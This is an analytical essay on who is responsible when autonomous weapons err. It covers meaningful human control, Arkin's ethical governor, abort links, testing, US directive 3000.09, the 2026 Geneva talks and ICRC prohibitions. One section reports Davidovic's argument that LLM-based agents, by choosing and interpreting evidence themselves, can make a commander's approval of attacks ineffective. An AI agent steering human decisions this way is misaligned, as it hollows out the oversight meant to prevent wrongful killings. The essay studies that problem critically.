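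On this account, a person whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on doesn't provide meaningful control. Meaningful control also doesn't require anyone to approve each attack at the last moment, though some critics of autonomous weapons insist that it does. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also reject the view that NATO's existing targeting procedures are sufficient, because a procedure can require a general to assess a weapon without making the general able to do it. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what the general would have to consider, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether anyone could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over.

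### The jammed valley again

In the earlier example, a commander sends a drone to find rocket launchers in a valley where the enemy jams all signals, and the drone attacks a bus. Whether the drone tracked the relevant facts depends on what its software responded to. If it recognises launchers by a long shape on the roof, it may identify every launcher correctly and still attack a bus carrying ladders.

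Tracking the commander's reasons is harder. Suppose that half an hour after launch the commander learns that refugees have started using the road. That is an overwhelming reason to call off the attack, but jamming stops the commander from sending the order. The drone can still track reasons, but only those that somebody anticipated. For example, its designers could have programmed it to hold fire whenever it detects a crowd. The longer the drone flies, the more likely it is to encounter a situation that nobody planned for.

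Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Suppose the developers know that the drone mistakes one bus in 20 for a launcher, but think it is the commander's job to decide whether that error rate is acceptable. The commander accepts that job but believes the drone rarely makes mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say such a case arguably leaves a responsibility gap, because no single person both understands the machine's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

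That conclusion seems hasty. Their condition covers anyone who is "in the position to understand", and a commander who could have learned the error rate by asking was in that position, so he is to blame for not asking. There is a gap in responsibility only if he had no reasonable way to find out, perhaps because his training never told him what to ask, and even then whoever designed the training may be at fault. Either way, the problem is easy to fix if somebody shows him the error rate before he decides.

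St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked through a similar case by hand in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*. They imagined a convoy of driverless trucks travelling from Kuwait into Iraq, where insurgents stop convoys to ambush them. A young man steps into the road, and a truck hits him. The researchers divided the incident into eight events, such as the truck detecting the man and reporting the collision. For each event that could have gone differently, they considered who had enough information to foresee the problem and enough control to change the result.

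The method leads investigators to three groups of people: those who planned and ran the operation, those who built or checked the truck, and those who wrote the procedures and training. If the truck failed to detect the man in ordinary conditions, the planners share responsibility with any designers who didn't tell them about the sensors' limits. If a sudden dust storm blinded the sensors, perhaps nobody is responsible. The method doesn't measure how much blame each person deserves, and St Amant and colleagues don't claim that it does. But it gives investigators more specific questions to ask than "was there a human in the loop?"

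### What the control is for

A commander who wanted to destroy buses and knew the drone would attack them could satisfy both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They think control is necessary for a weapon to be acceptable but doesn't guarantee that people will use the weapon well.

Whether that is a weakness depends on why one wants control. Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that most policies for reducing the risks of AI weapons rely on human control or judgement, although people can exercise it in several ways. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025), where she works, she wants each policy to state why it involves people, what kind of involvement it requires and exactly what it governs.

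The design depends on why a person is kept involved. If the purpose is to prevent mistakes, the person belongs wherever tests show that people catch the most errors, and possibly nowhere if the crew makes the results worse. If the purpose is to have somebody who is responsible, a well-informed decision before launch may be enough. Some people think that a machine violates human dignity when it decides whom to kill. For them, a person must decide about each target, however low the machine's error rate. In the valley, a careful commander could be responsible for the attack but could not decide about each target. He could prevent mistakes only while the traffic stayed roughly as he expected.

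A more pessimistic article, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), argues that some AI systems make human judgement ineffective even when a person approves every attack. It focuses on agents built on large language models, which can plan a task, use other software and revise the plan as results come in. Suppose a commander asks which of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. An agent could decide which cameras to consult, redirect a drone for a better view, notice a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and report the most likely truck. Nobody would have told it to look for blue, and it would have decided for itself when it had enough evidence.

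The commander then approves or rejects a conclusion after the agent has chosen and interpreted the evidence. Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine battlefield data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future, although she thinks a ban is unrealistic. She acknowledges that it is unclear how much progress armies have made with them. Lattice, a system from the American company Anduril, combines data from thousands of sensors and can give tasks to autonomous weapons, but there is no public evidence that it has a language model at its core. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

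Human intelligence officers also select and interpret evidence before a commander sees it, and few people think this makes the commander's judgement worthless. But the commander can question an officer, who can also be responsible for a careless report. Davidovic's argument is strongest where the commander has no time to check the evidence behind the agent's conclusion. It would be weaker if the agent had to show the original images and the evidence against its answer, and the commander had time to examine them. Doing this would sacrifice some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

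### Arkin's governor and adviser

An earlier design tried to make everything explicit in advance. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues were developing software to keep an armed robot within the law. One part, the "ethical governor", took its name from the device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. Whenever the robot was about to attack, the governor would go through these steps:

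1. Check that the identification of the target is certain enough for this mission. If not, hold fire.
2. Compare the attack with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules, such as a ban on attacking near cultural landmarks. If any of them applies, block the attack.
3. Check that the mission's orders require the attack. An attack that is merely permitted does not go ahead.
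4. Compare the available weapons and firing positions, and choose a combination that destroys the target with the least harm to civilians. If the harm would still be excessive, hold fire.

The other part was a "responsibility adviser" for the people in charge. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how an operator would use it to authorise a mission. The software would check the date of the operator's training and show any prohibitions that had changed since then. It would explain every rule that required the robot to use lethal force, and the operator would tick a box for each. It would also show similar past missions, with experts' opinions on whether they had been ethical. The operator could authorise the launch only after these steps.

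Operators could overrule the governor in two ways. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that one was "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". The other let an operator insist on an attack that the robot had refused, but only after explicitly accepting responsibility.

Arkin and colleagues thought that this solved Sparrow's problem of finding someone to hold responsible, but ticking a box cannot by itself make anyone deserve blame. The adviser is valuable because it gives operators information they might otherwise lack, and makes it hard for them to claim later that they lacked it. But someone who has to tick 30 boxes before every mission will probably stop reading them, just as most people don't read a website's terms and conditions.

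The larger problem is the first step, identifying the target. Arkin's team assumed that robots would eventually be able to do this accurately in battle and estimate how certain each identification was. A rule against attacking buses offers no protection if the software is 95 per cent certain that the bus is a launcher. The team also kept opaque machine learning out of the ethical software, so that people could inspect every rule, and allowed no learning during a mission. But modern vision software uses machine learning, so an engineer could read all the governor's rules and still not know why the software classified a particular vehicle as a launcher.

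Arkin's team demonstrated its prototype in simulated missions. Engineers have since made much more public progress on finding targets than on restraining attacks. The Molniya's small computer could recognise objects in flight, but nothing in the reports suggests that its software had anything like a governor. Nine years after Arkin's paper, St Amant and colleagues described their analysis as conceptual groundwork for software that could reason about responsibility. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* (2022) announced a later attempt to turn meaningful human control into properties that engineers can build, and called the task "far from trivial".

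### Commanding instead of controlling

Hepworth and colleagues think that control is the wrong goal. They list four elements that definitions of meaningful human control usually share: trained operators, a means of intervening in time, thorough testing, and an accountability framework that covers the weapon from design to disposal. The second element is the problem, because it needs a communications link that the enemy can jam, and because waiting for a person gives up the speed the army bought the machine for.

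One proposed alternative to direct control is "meaningful human command", which extends mission command to machines. The commander sets the purpose and specifies which events the machine must report. The machine chooses the method, within bounds that the army has tested and certified. Unlike direct control, this approach still makes sense when the radio fails.

The evidence that machines can work this way is thin. In 2020, Robert Bunker gave machines mixed ratings for how well they can share an understanding, follow intent and take initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all three ratings to yes, with qualifications only for understanding and initiative, largely on the basis of their story about a robot that evacuates a wounded soldier. Because they invented the story, it doesn't show that a real robot would understand what it needed to. They also say that the machine's design must provide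 "communication, communication, and communication". Much of this could take place before departure, when the robot repeats the plan back to the commander, but in their story the robot also sends updates on the way, and the commander approves its detour by radio.

They also argue that a chain of responsibility always exists because people decide to deploy the machine. But the tracing condition requires that at least one of those people be able to understand what the machine will do. A commander who gives clear intent to a drone whose error rate is unknown commands it but does not meet that condition.

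Devitt's 2023 paper has a related but more specific idea, which, according to Hepworth and colleagues, borrows from the documents in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander could likewise leave instructions for a drone to follow if it loses contact, such as to attack a launcher in the open but hold fire if more than five people are within 100 metres. A lawyer can check such an instruction before launch, and engineers can test whether the drone follows it. The approach has the same weakness as in medicine, where patients often end up in situations their documents don't mention.

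### Operators as dog handlers

Wood suggests that operators of autonomous weapons should think of themselves as handlers of working dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind or predict everything it will do, but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. The handler is also responsible for deciding when to let it off the leash. Wood prefers this to Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers because he thinks an army could never lawfully use a weapon as unpredictable as a frightened child.

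Wood thinks an army cannot just issue a finished AI system to its crews, much as a person who buys a trained dog cannot expect it to obey straight away. Handlers should take part while developers are still training the system, learn what data it uses, and try to trick it so that they see its mistakes for themselves. In the field, an officer may order a handler to carry out a task, but the handler decides whether the machine can lawfully be used for it. Afterwards the handler helps technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining.

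Wood admits that the comparison fails in several ways. A dog's mistake usually affects one place, but a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Dogs make mistakes because they are frightened or excited, while software fails because of programming errors, bad data or enemy interference, so handlers need to look for different signs. A dog can be sincere with its handler, but it is unclear how a machine could be. Armies also don't want soldiers to love machines that are meant to be expendable. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests instead letting handlers get used to a program that the army can load into one replaceable vehicle after another.

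The proposal would probably help most with machines that return from their missions. A crew that flies the same surveillance aircraft for a year and reviews its mistakes every evening could develop reliable instincts about it. Crews that launch one-way attack drones without a data link never find out what most of them hit, so they have little to learn from. Unlike a dog, a machine can also start behaving differently overnight because of a software update, while its handler's confidence stays the same.

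Wood also says that the handler is responsible for what the AI does. That is fair if the handler knew the risks and could refuse the launch, but not if the developers hid the test results or a colonel insisted on launching. In those cases, the title of "handler" would only make it easier to blame a sergeant for other people's failures.

### Limits on area, time and target type

Some simpler measures don't depend on a theory of how people and machines should work together. The most basic is to limit the area and duration of a weapon's attacks and the kinds of object it may target. Arkin and colleagues wanted people to confirm the permitted area and types of target before each mission and enter them as constraints in the robot's software. This addresses a failure of control, because a commander who will be unable to intervene can at least restrict what the weapon might encounter.

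Suppose that the drone in the valley attacks the first vehicle it takes for a launcher. A launcher comes into view every two hours on average, and the drone recognises 90 per cent of them. Six civilian vehicles an hour come into view, and the drone mistakes one in 20 for a launcher. Keeping the drone away from the main road reduces civilian traffic to one vehicle an hour, but launchers then come into view only every three hours. If vehicles appear at random, the results are as follows:

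| Limits | Chance of attacking a launcher | Chance of attacking a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, whole valley | 32% | 21% |
| Ten minutes, whole valley | 7% | 5% |
| One hour, away from the road | 25% | 4% |

The shorter flight makes the drone less dangerous mainly by reducing all its attacks, correct ones included. In both of the first two rows, it makes two wrongful attacks for every three correct ones. Moving the drone away from the road is much better, because the army avoids four-fifths of the wrongful attacks and loses about a fifth of the successful ones. Time limits are still valuable because the commander's information about the traffic gets worse with every hour.

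Limits on target type work similarly. A drone that attacks only working military radars will rarely hit a civilian, but it also won't attack soldiers in a pickup truck. An enemy who discovers the limits can shelter just outside them. Area limits also require the drone to determine its position, which is difficult when the enemy jams satellite navigation. And they don't help if operators choose the area badly. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently on its way to the place its operators had chosen.

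### A way to call off the attack

An abort link restores some of the control that a commander loses at launch. In the valley, it would let the commander respond to the news about the refugees. A supervisor who receives video could also correct a mistaken identification, given enough time and a reason to doubt the machine, but automation bias makes such a correction less likely.

The designer has to decide what the drone does if the link fails. If it continues the attack, the enemy can remove human control by jamming the link. If it breaks off, the enemy can protect every launcher by jamming, and the army loses the weapon's main advantage. A reasonable compromise might be for the drone to break off any attack over a town but continue one over an empty stretch of front line.

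A full video link also requires the drone to transmit, which may reveal its position. A drone with a simple receiver could take an abort command without transmitting. A commander who learned of a ceasefire or of civilians in the area could then call off the attack, but could not act on what the drone's camera showed. The signal would need protection against false abort commands from an enemy. Even so, a receiver is a much smaller disadvantage in combat than a video link, and it is hard to see why a drone flying towards a city should not have one.

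### Records of what happened

Logs help people understand an attack afterwards, but they don't give anyone control over it. St Amant and colleagues discuss a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store data from a robot's sensors, motors and AI system so that investigators could reconstruct the robot's decisions. They could then tell whether the drone in the valley mistook the bus for a launcher or aimed at a launcher and missed. That would help them decide whether to question the people who trained the vision software or those who built the steering, and would help engineers prevent further accidents.

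A recorder that survives an explosion adds weight and cost to a cheap drone, and sending the data home instead requires a link. An enemy who finds the wreckage may also learn how the weapon works. Ukrainian investigators learned a lot from the Molniyas because the drones' computers were unencrypted, and Russia now has a good reason to encrypt them. An army could encrypt its logs and keep the key for investigators, but then it controls the evidence against itself unless someone outside the army also holds a key.

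Records made before launch avoid most of these problems. They can include the order, the software version, its known error rates, the permitted area and the latest information about civilians there. They take minutes to make and stay at headquarters whatever happens to the drone. They would also show whether the commander knew about the one bus in 20.

### Tests after software changes

Test results apply only to the version of the software that the army tested. An update meant to improve recognition at dusk may make it worse at noon, and a commander who relies on the old figures would then overestimate how well the machine recognizes targets at noon. Arkin and colleagues required operators to accept in writing any change made to the robot's permanent rules since their training. The same requirement should apply to changes in the vision and flight software, since a fault in either can cause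 the machine to kill the wrong people.

Proper testing takes time. To be 95 per cent confident that the software mistakes fewer than one bus in 20 for a launcher, testers need to show it 59 buses without a mistake. For one in 100 they need about 300, and the buses have to resemble those in the valley. Meanwhile the enemy may change its camouflage or jamming every few weeks. If retesting takes a month, crews will spend that month with software that no longer works well, and some may die as a result.

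Armies can reduce the delay by matching the test to the change. They can run new vision software overnight on thousands of stored images, including every image that an earlier version got wrong. A change to the flight controls needs real flights, preferably over something as tall as an apartment building. Armies should not assume, without checking, that new software has the old error rate.

### Certifying the people

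Certification is meant to ensure that somebody meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend training and licensing because people need to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. A US Defense Department directive already calls for personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", but Wood notes that it does not specify how they should gain that understanding.

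A useful examination would test whether candidates know when the weapon fails. They might have to estimate how many of its alarms will be false on a road full of civilians, or recognise a mission where the weapon's test results don't predict how it will perform. The Patriot crews of 2003 knew how to operate their system but had little practice at spotting its false alarms. Commanders also need to pass, since they usually choose where the weapon is used and decide whether the risk is acceptable. A certificate should lapse when an update changes the weapon's behaviour.

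Requiring certificates is difficult in a war that kills trained crews faster than schools can replace them. An army that insists on them may have to leave drones unused while its soldiers are under attack, but if it makes exceptions, uncertified crews may soon outnumber certified ones. An emergency rule could let uncertified crews use the weapons only where civilians are unlikely to be present. Certified operators also need the authority to refuse a launch they consider too dangerous, because without it their certificates mainly show that they understood a risk they had no power to prevent.

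## Rules that governments have adopted and proposed

The US Defense Department has required its forces to test autonomous weapons and train the people who launch them since 2012, under directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on binding international rules.

### What the American directive requires

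Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person does not have to approve each attack, so the directive allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, although some news outlets have reported otherwise.

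In a 2018 white paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances. This flexibility is sensible, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while officers planning a drone attack on a town may have days. But it also makes the standard hard to enforce. If one commander sends a drone for ten minutes into a valley where radio signals are jammed, and another sends one for six hours, both can say they exercised appropriate judgment, and the phrase alone gives an investigator little basis for disagreeing.

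The directive also requires people who authorise or operate a weapon to use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The department must give them training and procedures that explain what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. If a commander did not know about a drone's failures, these duties help investigators work out whether the commander skipped the training or the department never provided it.

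The weapon also has to work against an enemy who adapts to it, and complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request input from an operator. A drone with no radio link cannot request input, so it would need a reliable way to detect when to break off. If the system changes, for instance by learning from new data, testers must check it again.

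### Review, exemptions and waivers

Some weapons need approval from senior officials as well as the usual tests. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the armed forces receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. This makes identifiable officials, whom an inquiry into a single attack would rarely reach, responsible for the decision to have such a weapon. But they approve a type of weapon and may know nothing about a particular launch.

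Exemptions from the senior review include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against missile attacks, and most semi-autonomous weapons. The directive as a whole excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. It probably would not cover software that only produces a list of suspected militants, as Israeli officers say Lavender did, although a wrong name on such a list can get someone killed.

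The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade sending a swarm of drones after a formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is uncertain whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for any unlawful attack they made. Treating the approval as lapsed would be safer, since the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

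An army could use the same ambiguity to reclassify a drone like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. It could call the propane tanks at a named petrol station a specific target group and describe the drone as semi-autonomous, although software picked the object and nobody could intervene. The drone might then avoid the senior review under the American rules.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires the department to notify it of any waiver, though legislators would have to pass a law to stop one. The department must also tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

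### The revision and the new command

In June 2026 the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. As of early December, no revised text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether anything has changed. Just Security's article, published during the review, recommended a clearer definition of target groups and rules for AI that helps plan attacks before anyone aims a weapon. For responsibility, the most important provisions to compare between the old and new texts will be the senior review, the waiver and the duty to retest weapons that change.

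The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and says the department will send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

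A single headquarters could make it easier to find out who was responsible for a badly trained crew or an untested drone. However, the memo describes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Letting the new command take over the senior review would be a mistake, because a general whose success depends on delivering drones quickly is badly placed to judge whether they are ready.

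### What the experts in Geneva agreed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026.

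According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report defines such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The definition includes systems that can do this even if their users normally keep them under closer control. It would probably cover the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but whose operators have made the final decision to attack. It would also have covered the quadcopters near Bakhmut before their crew switched them to AI mode. This is an advantage because rules on design and testing would apply before anyone turns on a weapon's autonomous mode.

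But the wording could also cover a loose network. Earlier drafts referred to components that were "functionally integrated", while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a network, one unit's radar may find a target, another's software may check it and a third's drone may attack it, and the next attack may involve a different combination. EJIL: Talk! points out that it may be impossible to determine in advance what such a weapon consists of. A reviewer would struggle to test it, and a commander might not know whose sensor had supplied the target.

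On human control, a draft under discussion in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. This adds "control" to the American directive's "judgment", but it is just as flexible. The July draft went into more detail. As the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it, that draft:

- required human judgement and control, and listed four measures for putting them into practice;
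- prohibited the use of a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires;
- required tests in realistic and varied conditions; and
- required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The adopted version may be weaker. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticizes it for not fully reflecting the progress the experts had made, but still considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

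The drafts were less specific about accountability. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the March draft's provision that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The draft also mentioned a "chain of human command and control". States had already agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions to use weapons "must be retained", as CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) notes. It is right not to hold machines responsible, but that does not settle which person in the chain is responsible, or what happens if everyone in it was careful.

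In the same statement, Stop Killer Robots argued that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. This goes too far, because a state can owe reparation for an attack that nobody could control, and an officer can be to blame for launching a weapon recklessly. The coalition is more convincing when it says users need to understand how the system works.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

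In November the convention's members met to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a treaty, but their proposal failed. On 21 November the conference agreed instead that experts would "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. By early September, more than 70 had accepted the experts' elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But under the consensus rule, a single state can block an agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reports that Russia prevented formal negotiations all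 week, so delegates talked informally. Several countries that wanted binding rules softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

They mainly argued that the people who wrote the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala also raised concerns about accountability at an earlier UN meeting, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), because it is unclear whom a court could hold responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, gave a practical reason for haste when he told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

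The United States wanted voluntary guidelines and proposed five more years of talks about them. It argues that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. Russia also holds that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and says that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Both countries are developing such weapons and have an interest in avoiding limits on them. Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

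The United States and Russia are partly right about the law, but existing duties are hard to enforce when the state that launched the weapon holds most of the evidence. Neither voluntary guidelines nor a treaty that only restated those duties would oblige that state to share the evidence. The provisions that the ICRC calls essential do not include an outside body with the power to inspect test results or launch orders.

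States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as other states did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty and would probably stay out of a new one.

### The Red Cross's prohibitions

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it is carrying soldiers, but they may have got off by the time a drone finds it, whereas a tank is much less likely to stop being a military target.

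Prohibitions of this kind make it easier to hold someone responsible. If states made it a crime to use a prohibited weapon, a prosecutor could convict a commander who knowingly launched one without proving that he foresaw a particular death. How much this would help depends on which attacks the rules cover:

| Rule | Zaporizhzhia drone | Bakhmut drones | Drone in the jammed valley |
|---|---|---|---|
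| No weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Probably prohibited: it flew over a city and nobody could recall it | Depends on whether the crew had good reason to think only enemy soldiers were there | Depends on the error rate and the traffic |
| No weapons that target people | Not prohibited: the target was probably a propane tank | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Only military objectives by nature | Prohibited: a petrol station's propane tank is not one | Prohibited: the drones could attack anything they found | Not prohibited: rocket launchers qualify |
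| No autonomous weapons at all | Prohibited, if the drone counts as autonomous | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The main objection to the rule on unpredictable weapons is that predictability is a matter of degree. Lawyers could disagree about whether a commander who knows only a drone's error rate can anticipate its effects. The rule is also close to the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks, as the ICRC acknowledges, which is partly why the ICRC wants the other two rules. Those are easier to apply because a lawyer can check before launch what kind of target the software is designed to attack. But they would not save the passengers on the bus, since the drone was designed to attack launchers and hit the bus by mistake.

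The ICRC has three reasons for prohibiting weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would use these weapons, and that the weapons would spread to armed groups and criminals. The opposing case is that an army short of soldiers might need armed machines to hold a trench against an infantry assault. The prohibition would force it to risk more of its own people, while still allowing a drone to kill the crew of a tank. If machines eventually learned to recognise a raised hand or a white flag better than frightened soldiers do, the prohibition might also lead to the deaths of people trying to surrender, but there is no good evidence so far that machines can do this. The ICRC has the better argument when nobody can call off the weapon,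 but its argument is weaker when an operator can see the trench and has time to stop an attack.

### A full ban

Around 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. This proposal is the simplest for assigning responsibility, because anyone who knowingly developed or launched such a weapon would be at fault for doing so, however carefully they had tested it.

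The best objection to a ban is that it would rule out weapons that might be more accurate than soldiers. In a second white paper from 2018, the US government argued that automated target identification and selection can help weapons hit military targets with less risk to civilians. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong vehicle in 4 per cent of attacks and a machine does so in 2 per cent. If an army carries out 1,000 attacks either way, banning the machine leads to 20 more wrongful attacks. But if the machine is so cheap that the army carries out 3,000 attacks with it, 60 will be wrongful, compared with 40 by soldiers. Supporters of the accuracy argument therefore need to show that the machine will not lead to many more attacks, or that the extra attacks are worth the harm they cause.

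Some of the benefit may also be available without full autonomy, because software can identify vehicles and steer a missile precisely while a person still approves the target. An army loses that option when the enemy jams its signals, so a ban would sacrifice the most benefit in places like the valley, where human supervision is impossible.

A ban would also be hard to verify. The Altius and the Bakhmut quadcopters could operate with or without human approval, and an inspector might not be able to tell from the aircraft which mode its crew intended to use. A state could comply in peacetime and change the software during a war. A ban would still give soldiers and engineers a clear reason to refuse to help, and make it harder for officers to claim they thought the weapon was acceptable.

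### Duties on states regardless of intent

A treaty could require states to test their weapons, train their crews and keep records. A state that skipped the tests would be in breach regardless of what its officers intended. Crootof's war torts would go further by making the state pay even if it had taken every care. Under either approach, victims would not have to show how much each person contributed to the harm.

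If strict liability covered only autonomous weapons, a state might prefer pilots even if they made twice as many mistakes. It would have to pay when a machine mistook a bus for a launcher, but might owe nothing when a pilot made the same mistake in good faith. States could avoid this by paying for civilian deaths whatever weapon caused them, as Crootof later proposed, but that would cost them more and make them even less likely to agree.

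A rich government might also treat compensation as an ordinary expense and never ask who approved the attack. The treaty should require an explanation as well as payment. None of this would help families in Zaporizhzhia much unless Russia joined the treaty and accepted a court's authority, which its conduct in Geneva makes unlikely.

### Liability for makers

Human Rights Watch notes significant legal obstacles to holding programmers and developers responsible under civil law. Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes new rules that would make manufacturers liable. Such rules are attractive because developers usually know more than anyone else about how their software fails, and can correct it before it reaches a battlefield. A company that expected to pay for wrongful attacks would have a strong financial reason to test its software in a wider range of conditions, such as the low light at dusk.

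However, the company does not choose where an army uses its drone. If it has warned the buyer about buses and a commander sends the drone over a busy road anyway, making the company pay seems unfair and might make the commander less careful. Companies would probably raise their prices or demand reimbursement from governments, passing the cost to taxpayers, and some careful firms might leave the market to less careful ones. Bringing claims against a state-owned factory in an enemy country, or a small workshop with no money, would also be difficult. Suppliers of general-purpose parts, such as the Nvidia computer in the Molniya, would need protection unless they knew what the buyer planned.

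A narrower rule would avoid much of this by making a company liable only if it hid test results or if its weapon made mistakes more often than the company had told the buyer. If the company had truthfully reported that the drone mistook one bus in 20 for a launcher, the officer who chose to send it over the road would be accountable for that decision.
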